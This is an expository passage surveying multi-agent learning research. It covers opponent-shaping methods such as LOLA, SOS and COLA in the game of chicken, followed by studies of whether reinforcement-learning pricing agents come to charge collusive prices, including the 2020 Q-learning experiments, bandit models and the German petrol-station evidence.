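where δ is the step size and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to the agent's own parameters. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, and tries to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). The number η, the look-ahead rate, sets how large a step the agent expects. Foerster and colleagues used a first-order approximation, which gives

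θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The new term multiplies two effects: how much the partner's policy matters to the agent's payoff, and how much the agent's policy changes the partner's next step. In chicken, using the probabilities x and y as the parameters, both effects are negative. A rise in y lowers V₁ at a rate of 1 + Cx, and a rise in x lowers the partner's slope at a rate of C. Their product is positive, so the LOLA agent's slope is

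1 − Cy + ηC(1 + Cx)

With C = 100 and η = 0.1, a LOLA agent's slope is 11 + 1,000x − 100y, where x is its own probability of going straight and y is its partner's. If both agents go straight half the time, the slope is −49 for a naive learner and +461 for a LOLA agent. A LOLA agent that goes straight more than 9% of the time has a positive slope whatever its partner does.

When a LOLA agent plays a naive learner, it becomes bolder, the learner backs down, and the LOLA agent soon gets a payoff of 1 in every round. Unless one of them starts out almost certain to swerve, two LOLA agents both become bolder until they crash every time. Even then, their slopes are still +911, because each agent updates as if the other were about to back down.

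### LOLA against itself

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, ran this contest with a crash payoff of −100 to each agent. They started pairs of agents from random policies, let them learn for 100 updates and averaged their payoffs over the whole run. The two agents' payoffs sum to zero unless they crash, so the two averages add up to −200 times the crash rate. The last column of the table gives crash rates calculated this way.

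| Pair | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.0 | 0.0 | About 0% |
| LOLA and naive | 0.94 | −0.97 | Under 0.1% |
| LOLA and LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 | 86% |
| M-FOS and naive | 0.97 | −1.03 | Under 0.1% |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 | Under 0.1% |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 | About 0.01% |

Two LOLA agents crashed about 8,600 times as often as agents playing the mixed equilibrium would. Lu and colleagues report that after one update, LOLA goes straight with high probability against most random policies.

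Two developers choosing between naive learning and LOLA are in effect playing another game of chicken. If both choose naive learning, each gets 0. If only one chooses LOLA, that developer gets 0.94 and the other gets −0.97. If both choose LOLA, each gets −85.96. In the same paper's repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA was the better choice whichever method the partner used, and two LOLA agents did better than two naive ones. A developer who had tested LOLA only in that game would therefore have had good reason to adopt it.

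Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), treats the whole learning process as a game. Each move in this larger game is a choice of policy for the next episode, and the reward is what that policy earns. The agent learns by trial and error how its choices affect its partner over many updates, so it doesn't need to know the partner's learning rule.

M-FOS also yields to an agent that commits first. When M-FOS had to start from a random policy, LOLA was already going straight after one update, and M-FOS yielded. When M-FOS could choose its starting policy, it got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5, which implies a crash rate of about 0.5%.

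Two M-FOS agents hardly ever crashed. Lu and colleagues trained them against naive learners at first, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The low crash rate therefore applies to agents that have trained against other M-FOS agents, and it might not hold for agents that two companies trained separately.

### Repairing the "arrogant" update

Before these experiments, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) had described LOLA's trouble with copies of itself in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. They call its behaviour "arrogant" and illustrate it with a tandem whose riders face in opposite directions. If the riders pedal with forces x and y, one gets 2x − (x + y)² and the other gets 2y − (x + y)², so each would like to pedal forwards while the other gives way.

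Two naive learners converge to x + y = 1, with a combined payoff of 0. Two LOLA agents push harder, because each expects the other to ease off in response. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, x + y rises to about 1.31, according to Hutter's formula, and the combined payoff falls to −0.82. Letcher and colleagues prove that LOLA leaves both agents worse off at any look-ahead rate for which it converges.

The proposed remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), shrinks the shaping term whenever it conflicts too strongly with a more cautious update called LookAhead. A LookAhead agent also predicts its partner's next step but does not try to influence it. SOS agents settle at the stable solutions of the tandem game.

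In chicken, however, the prediction alone can cause a crash. Suppose both agents always go straight, with C = 100 and η = 0.1. Each expects the other's probability of going straight to change by 0.1 × (1 − 100), from 1 to −8.9. This impossible value has the same effect in the formula as an extremely cooperative partner, giving LookAhead a slope of +891 towards going straight. Agreeing with LookAhead therefore doesn't prevent crashes. Hutter found that first-order versions of both LOLA and SOS ended in mutual crashes when the look-ahead rate was high.

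Hutter also tested exact versions, which calculate the payoff after the predicted step without the first-order approximation. With these, two SOS agents split into a hawk and a dove, as naive learners do. Two LOLA agents most often both swerved at intermediate look-ahead rates.

The agent with the higher look-ahead rate didn't always win. A LOLA agent with a rate of 3 averaged 33 against one with a rate of 1, which got about 10. But an agent with a rate of 10 got 0 against an agent with a rate of 1, which got 40. Two agents with a rate of 3 averaged about 21, hardly more than two naive learners.

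In Hutter's experiments, each agent could predict how the other would act and base its own choice on that prediction. Against an opponent with a rate of 1, an SOS agent with a rate of 3 learned to ignore its prediction and always go straight, like a driver who throws out the steering wheel. The opponent, which could still predict, learned to swerve.

Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, took up another possible cause, which is that a LOLA agent wrongly assumes its partner is naive. Assuming that the partner uses LOLA only moves the problem up a level, since that partner is still supposed to think it faces a naive learner. COLA (Consistent LOLA) trains two neural networks to produce updates f₁ and f₂ that are correct about each other:

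f₁ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = α ∇₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

In COLA, each agent's update is the right step given the update its partner will actually make. At high look-ahead rates in chicken, COLA agents swerved, while first-order LOLA and SOS agents crashed. Exact LOLA agents also swerved, even though they wrongly assumed a naive partner. In this game, the first-order approximation seems to have done more harm than the false assumption.

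Consistent updates don't always prevent arrogance either. Willi and colleagues prove that agents using them can still leave the stable solutions in the tandem game. COLA also requires access to the partner's payoffs and parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to share.

Agents that use exact updates can still crash. Lu and colleagues print the exact formula for LOLA, and their agents crashed 86% of the time. Suppose two agents use that formula with step sizes of 1, adjust the log-odds of going straight, and start at 50%. Each predicts that the other is about to swerve almost every time, so both go straight more often. After about a dozen updates, each goes straight more than 90% of the time. Willi and colleagues' results point the other way, so the outcome probably depends on step sizes and starting policies as well as on the formula.

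### Predicting a partner without shaping it

An agent can also model its opponent without trying to change it. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) extends Q-learning to do this. The agent keeps a value Q(s, a, b) for each combination of state, own action and opponent's action, and a belief about how likely each opponent's action is. It picks the action with the highest average value under that belief. The belief can come from counting the opponent's past actions or from reasoning about what the opponent would do if it were making predictions too.

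In chicken with C = 100, such an agent goes straight only if it estimates a less than 1% chance that its partner will go straight too. It therefore yields to any partner committed to going straight, and better predictions only make it yield sooner.

Two identical predictors can crash far more often than they would in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose each estimates its partner's probability of going straight from the share of past rounds in which the partner did so, and both start with an estimate of zero. They crash in the first round, swerve for about 100 rounds until the estimate drops below 1%, and then crash again. Each goes straight 1% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but always in the same rounds as its partner. They therefore crash in 1 round in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, and each loses an average of 1 per round. Any lasting difference between their records would break the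 pattern, but copies of the same software may well start with the same records.

More recent methods combine prediction and shaping. One is LOQA, published in 2024, which Gallego and colleagues describe in a later revision of their 2019 paper as shaping opponents modelled as Q-learners with randomised choices. LOLA needs the partner's policy parameters or an estimate of them, while Gallego and colleagues' own agent needs only observed behaviour. A method that needs less information is easier to use against unfamiliar agents, but going straight is still rewarding against a partner that adapts.

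### Agents with human-like loss aversion

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, paired ordinary Q-learners with simulated humans who followed prospect theory. In this model from behavioural economics, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight, here 2.25 times as much as gains of the same size. A crash had a payoff of −10, so agents in the mixed equilibrium would go straight 10% of the time and crash in 1% of rounds.

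Loss aversion should make an agent swerve sooner. With a reference point of 0 and undistorted probabilities, the simulated human should swerve once its partner goes straight more than about 6% of the time, compared with 10% for an ordinary agent. But when two simulated humans that knew all the payoffs played each other without memory of earlier rounds, both went straight and crashed in every round.

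Their decision rule explains this better than loss aversion does. Each agent assumed that its partner would make the best reply to whatever it did. It therefore expected to get 1 by going straight, because the partner would swerve, and −1 by swerving, because the partner would go straight. An agent with no loss aversion would also go straight. The rule treats the partner as someone who moves second and always gives way, much as LOLA does. These agents never learned from the crashes and kept going straight, which gave them a significant advantage against partners that did learn.

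Simulated humans that learned from experience mostly reached the usual outcome, in which only one agent yields, although a few pairs were unstable. The simulated humans did better than the Q-learners under two of the three methods for setting the reference point.

When agents could remember the last two rounds, some pairs still split and others settled on swerving about 80% or 60% of the time. If the two agents in a pair chose independently, they would crash in 4% or 16% of rounds and lose an average of 0.4 or 1.6 per round. But Waldner and colleagues report that average payoffs for most learning pairs were close to zero, so those agents were probably using their memory to avoid going straight in the same round, perhaps by taking turns. The Q-learners had no clear advantage over the simulated humans. No real people took part, so the study tested only one model of human choice.

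### Taking turns and shared signals

One advantage of taking turns over always swerving is that it needs no threat to keep it going. In each round, one agent swerves and the other goes straight, which is already an equilibrium of the stage game, so neither can gain by breaking the pattern. When both agents always swerve, either could gain by going straight, so they need a threat to prevent it.

Whether taking turns also pays more than both agents always swerving depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 0, 1 and −1, both arrangements average 0. With Hutter's payoffs, taking turns averages 20 and always swerving averages 30, while in Melting Pot's chicken taking turns pays more.

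Agents that alternate still have to settle who goes straight first, but this matters much less than who wins every round. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always wins gets a discounted total of 100, and one that always loses gets −100. If they alternate, whoever goes straight first gets about 0.5 and the other gets about −0.5. Identical agents could choose at random, each going straight 1% of the time until exactly one of them does. This takes about 50 rounds on average, with a 0.5% chance of a crash along the way.

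A shared random signal can immediately determine which driver yields. Suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver equally likely to get green. The driver with the red light expects the other to go straight, so it swerves and gets −1 instead of −C. The driver with the green light expects the other to swerve, so it goes straight. This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A signal gives each player a recommended action, and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey.

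The signal can also tell both drivers to swerve in some rounds. With Hutter's payoffs, swerving is the better reply if the other driver goes straight at least a quarter of the time. Suppose the signal tells both drivers to swerve in 60% of rounds and only one of them in the rest. When a driver is told to swerve, there is a 25% chance that the other has been told to go straight, which is just enough for the driver to obey. Both drivers average 26 and never crash, compared with 20 for the hawk and dove.

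Learning agents can discover such an arrangement if they both observe the signal, but it may not be fair. If two naive learners have a separate policy for each signal, one will learn to yield and the other to go straight under each signal, depending on their starting policies. With two signals and random starts, the same agent yields under both in half of all pairs. With ten signals, the same agent yields under all of them in only 1 pair in 512, although an uneven split is still common.

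An agent can still commit to going straight when there is a signal. A LOLA agent that goes straight on red as well as green will teach a naive partner to swerve on both, and will then win every round. The conflict disappears only if both agents follow the signal or something outside the game forces them to.

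## How learning agents come to charge high prices

High prices can persist in a pricing game because each agent expects its rival to punish a price cut, as two GRIM players in the kettle market would. They can also persist because neither agent has learned that a cut would raise its profit. Customers lose as much either way, but in the second case prices may fall once an agent discovers this or meets a different rival.

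### The standard market

Most of the experiments use the same small market. Two firms each pay c = 1 to make a unit, and logit demand divides the customers between them. If firm i charges pᵢ and its rival charges pⱼ, firm i sells to a share of customers equal to

qᵢ = e^((a − pᵢ)/μ) / ( e^((a − pᵢ)/μ) + e^((a − pⱼ)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) )

and earns (pᵢ − c)qᵢ. The number a = 2 stands for the quality of the goods and a₀ = 0 for the appeal of buying nothing. The number μ = 0.25 sets how different the two goods seem to customers. With a smaller μ, more of them switch for a small saving.

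A firm that takes its rival's price as given maximizes its profit by charging p = c + μ/(1 − q), where q is its own share. When both firms do this, they charge 1.47 and earn 0.22 each. A single owner of both firms would charge c + μ/(1 − 2q), or 1.92, and earn 0.34 from each.

If both firms charge 1.92, one of them can raise its profit to 0.41 by cutting its price to 1.66, which leaves its rival with 0.20. The rival can deter this cut by threatening to charge the Nash price forever afterwards, provided the discount factor γ is at least 0.39. The experiments usually set γ at 0.95, which is high enough for this threat to sustain collusion.

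The collusion index places a price on a scale from the Nash price (0) to the joint-monopoly price (1):

collusion index = (p − p_Nash) / (p_monopoly − p_Nash)

Many papers instead report the profit gain, which applies the same formula to profits. The two measures can differ a lot, as the table shows for firms that charge the same price.

| Price charged by both | Collusion index | Profit each | Profit gain | Customers who buy nothing |
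|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (Nash) | 0% | 0.223 | 0% | 6% |
| 1.60 | 28% | 0.272 | 43% | 9% |
| 1.70 | 50% | 0.304 | 71% | 13% |
| 1.80 | 72% | 0.327 | 91% | 18% |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 100% | 0.337 | 100% | 27% |

Profit changes little near its maximum, so the profit gain approaches 100% well before the price reaches the monopoly level. The names also vary between papers. For example, *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) calls the profit gain the "collusion index".

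Agents usually choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. An agent that picks among them at random charges 1.70 on average, which gives a collusion index of 50%, so a high average price is weak evidence that agents have learned anything.

In the standard version, each agent remembers the last pair of prices. This gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and a Q-table with 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

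### The 2020 experiments

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello made this market the standard one with their 2020 article *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They trained pairs of tabular Q-learners that were given no information about demand or each other. After t periods, each agent chose at random with probability ε = e^(−βt), which falls over time. With β = 10⁻⁵, an agent makes about 100,000 random choices, or about 30 for each entry in its table if they are evenly spread.

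A run ended when each agent's preferred price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, which took about a million periods. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, explains that it took so long because agents can learn to collude only once most of the exploration is over. A rival that prices at random doesn't respond to what the agent does, so a collusive strategy is never the best reply to it. Prices first fell towards the Nash level and then rose.

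Two agents ended with a profit gain of about 85%. They would earn that gain if both charged a steady price of about 1.77, which corresponds to a collusion index of 65%. Profit gains ranged from roughly 70% to 90% across the learning and exploration rates in the main experiments. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, and it was generally smaller when agents were less patient.

Calvano and his co-authors attributed the high prices to learned punishment, which the next section examines. Others doubted that the result would carry over to real markets. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, argued that simple simulated markets let researchers use simple algorithms and avoid many of the problems that learning systems face in practice. Speed was an obvious difficulty, since a million periods would take about 114 years if prices changed once an hour.

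### Too little exploration

An agent that has stopped experimenting may keep its price high because its estimate of what a lower price would earn is outdated. Suppose two agents without memory each charge 1.80 in the logit market and earn 0.327. Each estimates that charging 1.60 would earn 0.272, based on a time when both charged 1.60. A cut to 1.60 would now earn 0.363, but an agent that always picks the price with the highest estimate never discovers this.

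If the agent explores 1% of the time over 15 prices, it tries 1.60 about once in 1,500 rounds. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0, the entry for 1.60 overtakes the entry for 1.80 after nine tries, or about 13,500 rounds. If exploration fades before then, the agent may never cut its price, even with no threat of punishment.

Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov tested this explanation in *Collusion by Mistake* (2024). They found that Q-learners that explored enough did not collude, according to Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner's *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2026). Conjeaud and colleagues add that more advanced algorithms in the 2024 study earned more than Q-learners without colluding. One would expect this if the Q-learners had overlooked profitable price cuts.

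### Changing prices at the same moment

Agents without memory can also return to high prices together after charging low ones. Suppose two of them play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, where "cooperate" means charging a high price. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0, each starts with an entry of 3.5 for the low price and 2 for the high one. Both charge the low price and earn 1, so their entries for the low price fall. After nine rounds these entries are 1.97, below the 2 for the high price, and both agents switch in the same round. Each now earns 3, which raises the entry for the high price, so they keep charging it.

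If only one agent had switched to the high price, it would have earned 0. Its entry for the high price would have fallen from 2 to 1.8, and it would have gone straight back to the low price. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza called this "spontaneous coupling" in 2023. It depends on the agents changing prices at the same time and updating only the entry for the price they charged.

Conjeaud and colleagues tested the second condition. In their model, each firm changes its price at random moments, and they varied the probability that the other firm changes its price at the same moment. They first ran Q-learners without memory 100 times for each setting, with 20 prices and a constant exploration rate. Profits were well above the Nash level when the firms explored little and always changed prices at the same time, but barely above it when they never changed prices at the same time.

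More exploration lowered the profit gain at first, then raised it. The later rise occurred because agents that explore a lot often charge high prices by chance, not because they learned to.

In a second experiment with two prices, the agents changed prices together for 100,000 updates, alternating between high-price and low-price phases. Conjeaud and colleagues then made the timing of each agent's price changes independent. An agent that tried the high price now usually found its rival still at the low one. The pair stopped returning to joint high prices and charged the low price most of the time.

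Agents with memory coped better, depending on what they could see of their rival's prices. If each agent saw its rival's current price, profits stayed very high even when the firms never changed prices at the same time. If it saw only the rival's average price since its own last price change, profits under independent timing were barely above those of agents that priced at random. Each setting was run only ten times, so small differences between settings mean little, but the difference between the two kinds of information is large.

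### Correlated errors

Firms often experiment with prices without taking their rivals into account. If two rivals happen to raise and lower prices together, each underestimates how many customers a price rise drives away.

Bichler and colleagues use a market with linear demand that makes the size of this error easy to calculate. A firm charging p against a rival charging r sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r units and has no costs. The Nash price is 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price is 0.80. Suppose that whenever the firm raises its price by 1, its rival's price tends to rise by k. If the firm ignores r, its sales seem to fall by 0.9 − 0.6k instead of 0.9. Two firms that both make this mistake settle at

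p = 0.48 / (1.2 − 0.6k)

With k = 0 the price is 0.40, the Nash equilibrium price. With k = ½ it is 0.53, a collusion index of 33%. With k = 1 it is 0.80, and each firm charges the monopoly price, believing that this maximises its own profit.

In a 2021 experiment, Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai had two agents set prices in a market with linear demand. The agents were bandit learners, which estimate the payoff of each action from their own past results and do not track the state. They used an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which picks the price with the highest sum of average past profit and a bonus for prices the agent has rarely tried. When profits contained little random noise, the agents' price experiments became correlated and they ended up charging supracompetitive prices. More noise weakened this effect.

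### Bandits in a prisoner's dilemma

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) shows when two bandit learners come to prefer the high price in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent sees only its own payoffs and doesn't know it has a rival.

With payoffs scaled so that S = 0 and T = 1, let m_H be the share of an agent's high-price rounds in which its rival also charged the high price, and m_L the share of its low-price rounds in which the rival also charged the low price. The high price has then earned R·m_H on average, and the low price 1 − (1 − P)m_L. The high price looks better if

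R·m_H + (1 − P)m_L > 1

If the rival's choices are unrelated to the agent's own, m_H and m_L add up to 1. The left-hand side is then a weighted average of R and 1 − P, which are both below 1, so the low price always looks better. The high price can look better only if the agents match each other's prices more often than they would by chance. In the game with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the scaled values are R = 0.75 and P = 0.25. If matches are equally common at both prices, the agents must match in more than two-thirds of rounds for the high price to look better.

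How often agents match depends on how they explore. Douglas and colleagues prove that bandits that explore at a constant rate forever always end up preferring the low price. Q-learners without memory also explored at a constant rate but behaved differently, probably because a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate gives old results less and less weight and can keep cycling between high and low prices, while these bandits average over their whole history.

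Agents that explore and then commit to the better price can settle on either high or low prices. In the game above, two agents that choose at random for ten rounds have about a one-in-six chance of choosing the same price in more than two-thirds of them. After 100 rounds the chance is below 1 in 1,000. Longer exploration therefore protects customers from high prices in this case.

Longer exploration doesn't reliably help when exploration fades gradually. Early on, the agents often charge low prices at the same time, which makes the low price look like a poor choice. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, high prices became likely when P/R was below about ¼. In the kettle market with prices of 20 and 19, P/R is 0.9, so such agents would probably compete.

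Identical agents with no randomness in their choices always learn to charge the high price. They start with the same history and receive the same payoffs, so they always choose the same price. Neither ever observes the payoff from undercutting the other, and the high price looks better because the payoff when both charge it (R) is greater than the payoff when both charge the low price (P). UCB agents reach the same outcome for most settings of the exploration bonus, even if they break ties at random.

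Small differences between the agents make the outcome hard to predict. Douglas and colleagues gave two UCB agents different exploration bonuses in 73,000 simulations with random payoffs, and 41% ended with both preferring the high price. When one agent started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38% ended that way.

In a logit market with 100 prices from 0 to 10 and a Nash price of 3, UCB agents learned to charge the maximum when demand had no noise. The demand formula gives customers no option to buy nothing, so the agents lose no customers when they raise prices together, and the maximum is the best joint price. Adding noise to demand lowered the UCB agents' prices.

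### Algorithms that reach the Nash price

Bichler and colleagues prove that "mean-based" algorithms end up at or next to the Nash price. A mean-based algorithm rarely picks a price if another would have earned clearly more on average against the prices its rivals actually charged. The average for each price covers every past round, including those in which the agent charged a different one. Exp3, a well-known example, estimates these averages from its own profits.

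The proof rules out prices step by step. In the logit market, suppose no firm can charge more than 2.00. The best reply to 2.00 is about 1.69, and the best reply to any lower price is lower still, so mean-based agents eventually stop charging more than 1.69. Once neither firm charges more than that, the best reply to the highest remaining price is 1.57, then 1.51, and so on down to 1.47. The same argument rules out low prices, starting from the lowest. With a fixed grid of prices, at most two neighbouring prices remain for each firm.

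The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. Versions of Exp3 that satisfy its conditions reduce their exploration so slowly that Bichler and colleagues consider them impractical, so they also tested four faster bandit algorithms that the theorem doesn't cover. They ran each combination ten times for 250,000 rounds in five duopolies with winner-takes-all, linear or logit demand.

Only pairs of UCB agents reached high prices, and their results varied widely between runs. Exp3 with constant exploration, ε-greedy learning and Thompson sampling all ended near the Nash price. Thompson sampling draws a random guess of each price's payoff from the agent's current beliefs and picks the price with the highest guess. Pairs of different algorithms almost always ended near the Nash price too. With more than three sellers, even identical UCB agents charged much less.

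These results fit those of Douglas and colleagues. When agents have no memory, high prices depend mostly on how closely their experiments match. Two shops that buy the same software might experiment in matching ways without any contact, while shops with different software usually would not.

### Faster learners

Frick trained more modern agents in the logit duopoly to see whether they could collude sooner than Q-learners. He used soft actor-critic, an algorithm with two neural networks. The critic estimates the long-run value of each price given the last pair of prices, and the actor turns these estimates into a probability distribution over prices. The algorithm rewards the actor for keeping some randomness, but the actor can explore less in states where one price is clearly best.

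The networks learn faster than a Q-table for two reasons. Prices are continuous, so the agent can use a result at 1.60 to learn something about 1.61, and the networks train on batches of past experience instead of only the latest round. The agents maximise average profit without discounting. Frick argues that a discount factor makes little sense for short pricing periods, since a factor of 0.99 every half hour would make profits a year away almost worthless.

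After 50,000 periods, the average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30%. Gains in individual runs ranged from 10% to 60%, and about one run in ten exceeded 50%. If both firms charged the same price, a 30% gain would mean a price of 1.56, which is only 6% above the Nash price and gives a collusion index of 19%.

The average trained pair had a lower profit gain than agents that price at random, which reach 40% in this market. Profits alone are therefore not enough to show that the trained agents learned to collude. Frick relies on a forced price-cut test, which 36% of the tested agents passed. The next section discusses this test.

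He also reports that PPO, the policy gradient method used in several stag hunt experiments, reached a profit gain above 80% in about 5,000 periods. PPO raised prices faster than the other algorithms, but it was also the only one that had clearly failed to learn a good reply. Its agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a rival could have exploited them.

The average profit gain was 25% with three soft actor-critic agents and lower still with four, which took about twice as long to learn. Frick shortened the training from about a million periods to 50,000, but that is still nearly six years if prices change hourly. The result also assumes identical firms, steady demand and no new competitors throughout.

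### When designers choose the settings

In most of these experiments, the researcher gives both agents the same settings, but real firms would choose their own. The design of the algorithm then becomes a game in itself, like the choice between LOLA and naive learning in chicken.

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) simulated a game in which two designers each picked a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learner. Each setting had ten possible values. The two Q-learners then played 40,000 rounds of a pricing game, and each designer's payoff was its agent's average profit, including profit made during learning. The researchers simulated each of the million combinations 40 times, which took a week of parallel computing.

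The pricing game was simpler than the logit duopoly. Firms chose prices from 0 to 6 and had no production costs. The firm with the lower price, p, sold 6 − p units, and the other sold none. If both charged the same price, they split the sales.

In the only equilibrium, both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.28 and a discount factor of 0.22. Agents with these settings changed their prices often and earned only slightly more than the competitive profit.

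The low discount factor helps to explain why. At the joint-monopoly price of 3, each firm earns 4.5 per round, while a firm that undercuts to 2 earns 8 once. Even if the rival then left it with no profit forever, keeping the price at 3 would be worthwhile only with a discount factor of at least 0.44. The equilibrium agents have a lower discount factor than that, so no threat would stop them from undercutting.

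Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strong collusion requires designers to coordinate their settings, and they regard such coordination as explicit collusion. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because designers could choose only constant exploration rates. It doesn't show that a firm would lose by letting exploration fade, as it did in the 2020 experiments. The experiment also counts profits during training, which penalises exploration. A firm that trained its agent in a simulator first would avoid that penalty.

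The two firms' combined profit was highest when their agents had different settings. One agent learned fast and explored often, while the other learned slowly, explored little and earned more. A firm would be unlikely to choose the less profitable settings on its own, which supports the view that reaching the highest combined profit requires some agreement between the designers.

### German petrol stations

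The best-known field evidence comes from a 2023 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. Frick reports that average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted pricing software, but did not change significantly when only one did. The rise happened gradually over a couple of years.

The comparison between one adopter and two is the strongest part of the design. If the software had only helped a station judge demand or save costs, a lone adopter should have gained too. It did not, which suggests that the software changed how stations competed.

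But the researchers could not observe when a station adopted the software. They inferred it from sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes, so some stations may be misclassified. A station might also have adopted the software because it expected local conditions to change. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at a single station. This works only if whatever led a brand to adopt did not affect its margins in other ways.

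Even if joint adoption did raise margins, the data do not show how. Stations might have learned to punish price cuts, experimented with prices at the same time, or bought software from the same supplier with similar rules built in. The timing doesn't show which of these happened either. Two years of hourly prices is about 17,500 periods, far fewer than the million that the Q-learners needed and about a third of what Frick's agents needed. The stations' software may have started with better information than the simulated agents, or it may have worked differently.

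## Whether the pricing agents punish each other

In a simulation, researchers can see what price each agent would charge after any combination of past prices, which they could not see at the German petrol stations. They still disagree about whether the Q-learners in the standard duopoly keep prices high by punishing price cuts, partly because they differ on what counts as punishment.

### Three meanings of collusion

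Some researchers use "algorithmic collusion" for any lasting supracompetitive price that learning agents reach without anyone designing them to. Bichler and colleagues do so, citing Ibrahim Abada and his co-authors, who argue that the prices, not the policies behind them, harm customers.

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed a narrower definition in 2018, under which firms collude if their strategies form a reward-punishment scheme. In such a scheme, a firm is rewarded for keeping its price high and punished afterwards if it doesn't. Agents that keep their prices high only because they have stopped exploring are not colluding by this definition.

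A scheme can also rest on a threat that neither firm would want to carry out. Suppose each firm in the standard duopoly threatens to charge its cost of 1 forever after any price cut. Neither firm gains by cutting, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. But if a cut did happen, both firms would earn nothing from then on, and either could do better by raising its price. A scheme is subgame-perfect if following it is each firm's best choice after every history, including those in which a firm has already broken it.

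James Friedman's 1971 trigger strategy, a version of GRIM in which the punishment is the Nash price, passes this test because neither firm can gain by being the only one to change its price from the Nash price. Dilip Abreu's penal codes, from the 1980s, allow harsher but shorter punishments. A firm accepts a period of very low profit because completing the punishment brings back the high price, while skipping it restarts the punishment.

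### When a threat deters a price cut

Let π_M be a firm's profit per round when both charge the monopoly price, π_D its profit in the round when it undercuts, and π_N its profit at the Nash price. As with two GRIM players, a firm compares π_M/(1 − γ) from keeping the high price with π_D + γπ_N/(1 − γ) from undercutting, so the high price is at least as good when

γ ≥ (π_D − π_M) / (π_D − π_N)

In the standard duopoly, π_M is 0.3375, π_D is 0.4117 and π_N is 0.2230. This gives 0.0742/0.1887, the threshold of about 0.39 mentioned earlier.

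At the usual γ of 0.95, a one-round punishment would also work. If both firms charge the Nash price for one round and then return to the monopoly price, the firm that undercut loses 0.1145 in that round. This outweighs its gain of 0.0742 from undercutting when γ is at least 0.65. Agents that remember only the last pair of prices could therefore sustain the monopoly price in principle.

A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift punishes price cuts in a game with two prices. The agent charges the high price if both firms charged the same price in the last round, and the low price otherwise. After a cut, both firms charge the low price for one round and then return to the high one. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a cut gains 1 and loses 2 in the next round, so it isn't profitable when γ is at least ½. Joining in the punishment is also each player's best reply, so the strategy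 is subgame-perfect. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learners in a simplified market learned this strategy. Q-learning can therefore produce real punishment in some markets, and the dispute is about whether it did so in the standard duopoly.

### The forced price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) adopted Harrington's definition of collusion, so they needed to show more than high prices. They took 1,000 trained pairs and forced one agent in each to undercut its rival for a single round by charging the best reply to the rival's price. Both agents followed their learned policies again from the next round on.

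The rival typically cut its own price in the round after the forced cut, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. When both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. The agent that undercut lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Other one-round cuts were almost never profitable either. No pair learned a permanent punishment like GRIM. Calvano and his co-authors attribute this to exploration, because a random price would eventually have trapped both agents in the punishment.

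To conclude from this pattern that the agents punish each other, one has to accept several further claims:

1. The rival cuts its price because the other agent departed from their usual prices, as a punisher would.
2. The recovery is part of the scheme and would not have happened anyway.
3. The undercutting agent loses more in later rounds than it gained at first.
4. No other way of departing from the usual prices pays better.
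5. Each agent carries the punishment rule itself, and would use it against other rivals too.

The 2020 test directly measures only the third claim. Harrington's definition doesn't require the fifth, since two firms could have a scheme that works only between them, but the fifth claim matters to anyone who wants to inspect one firm's software on its own.

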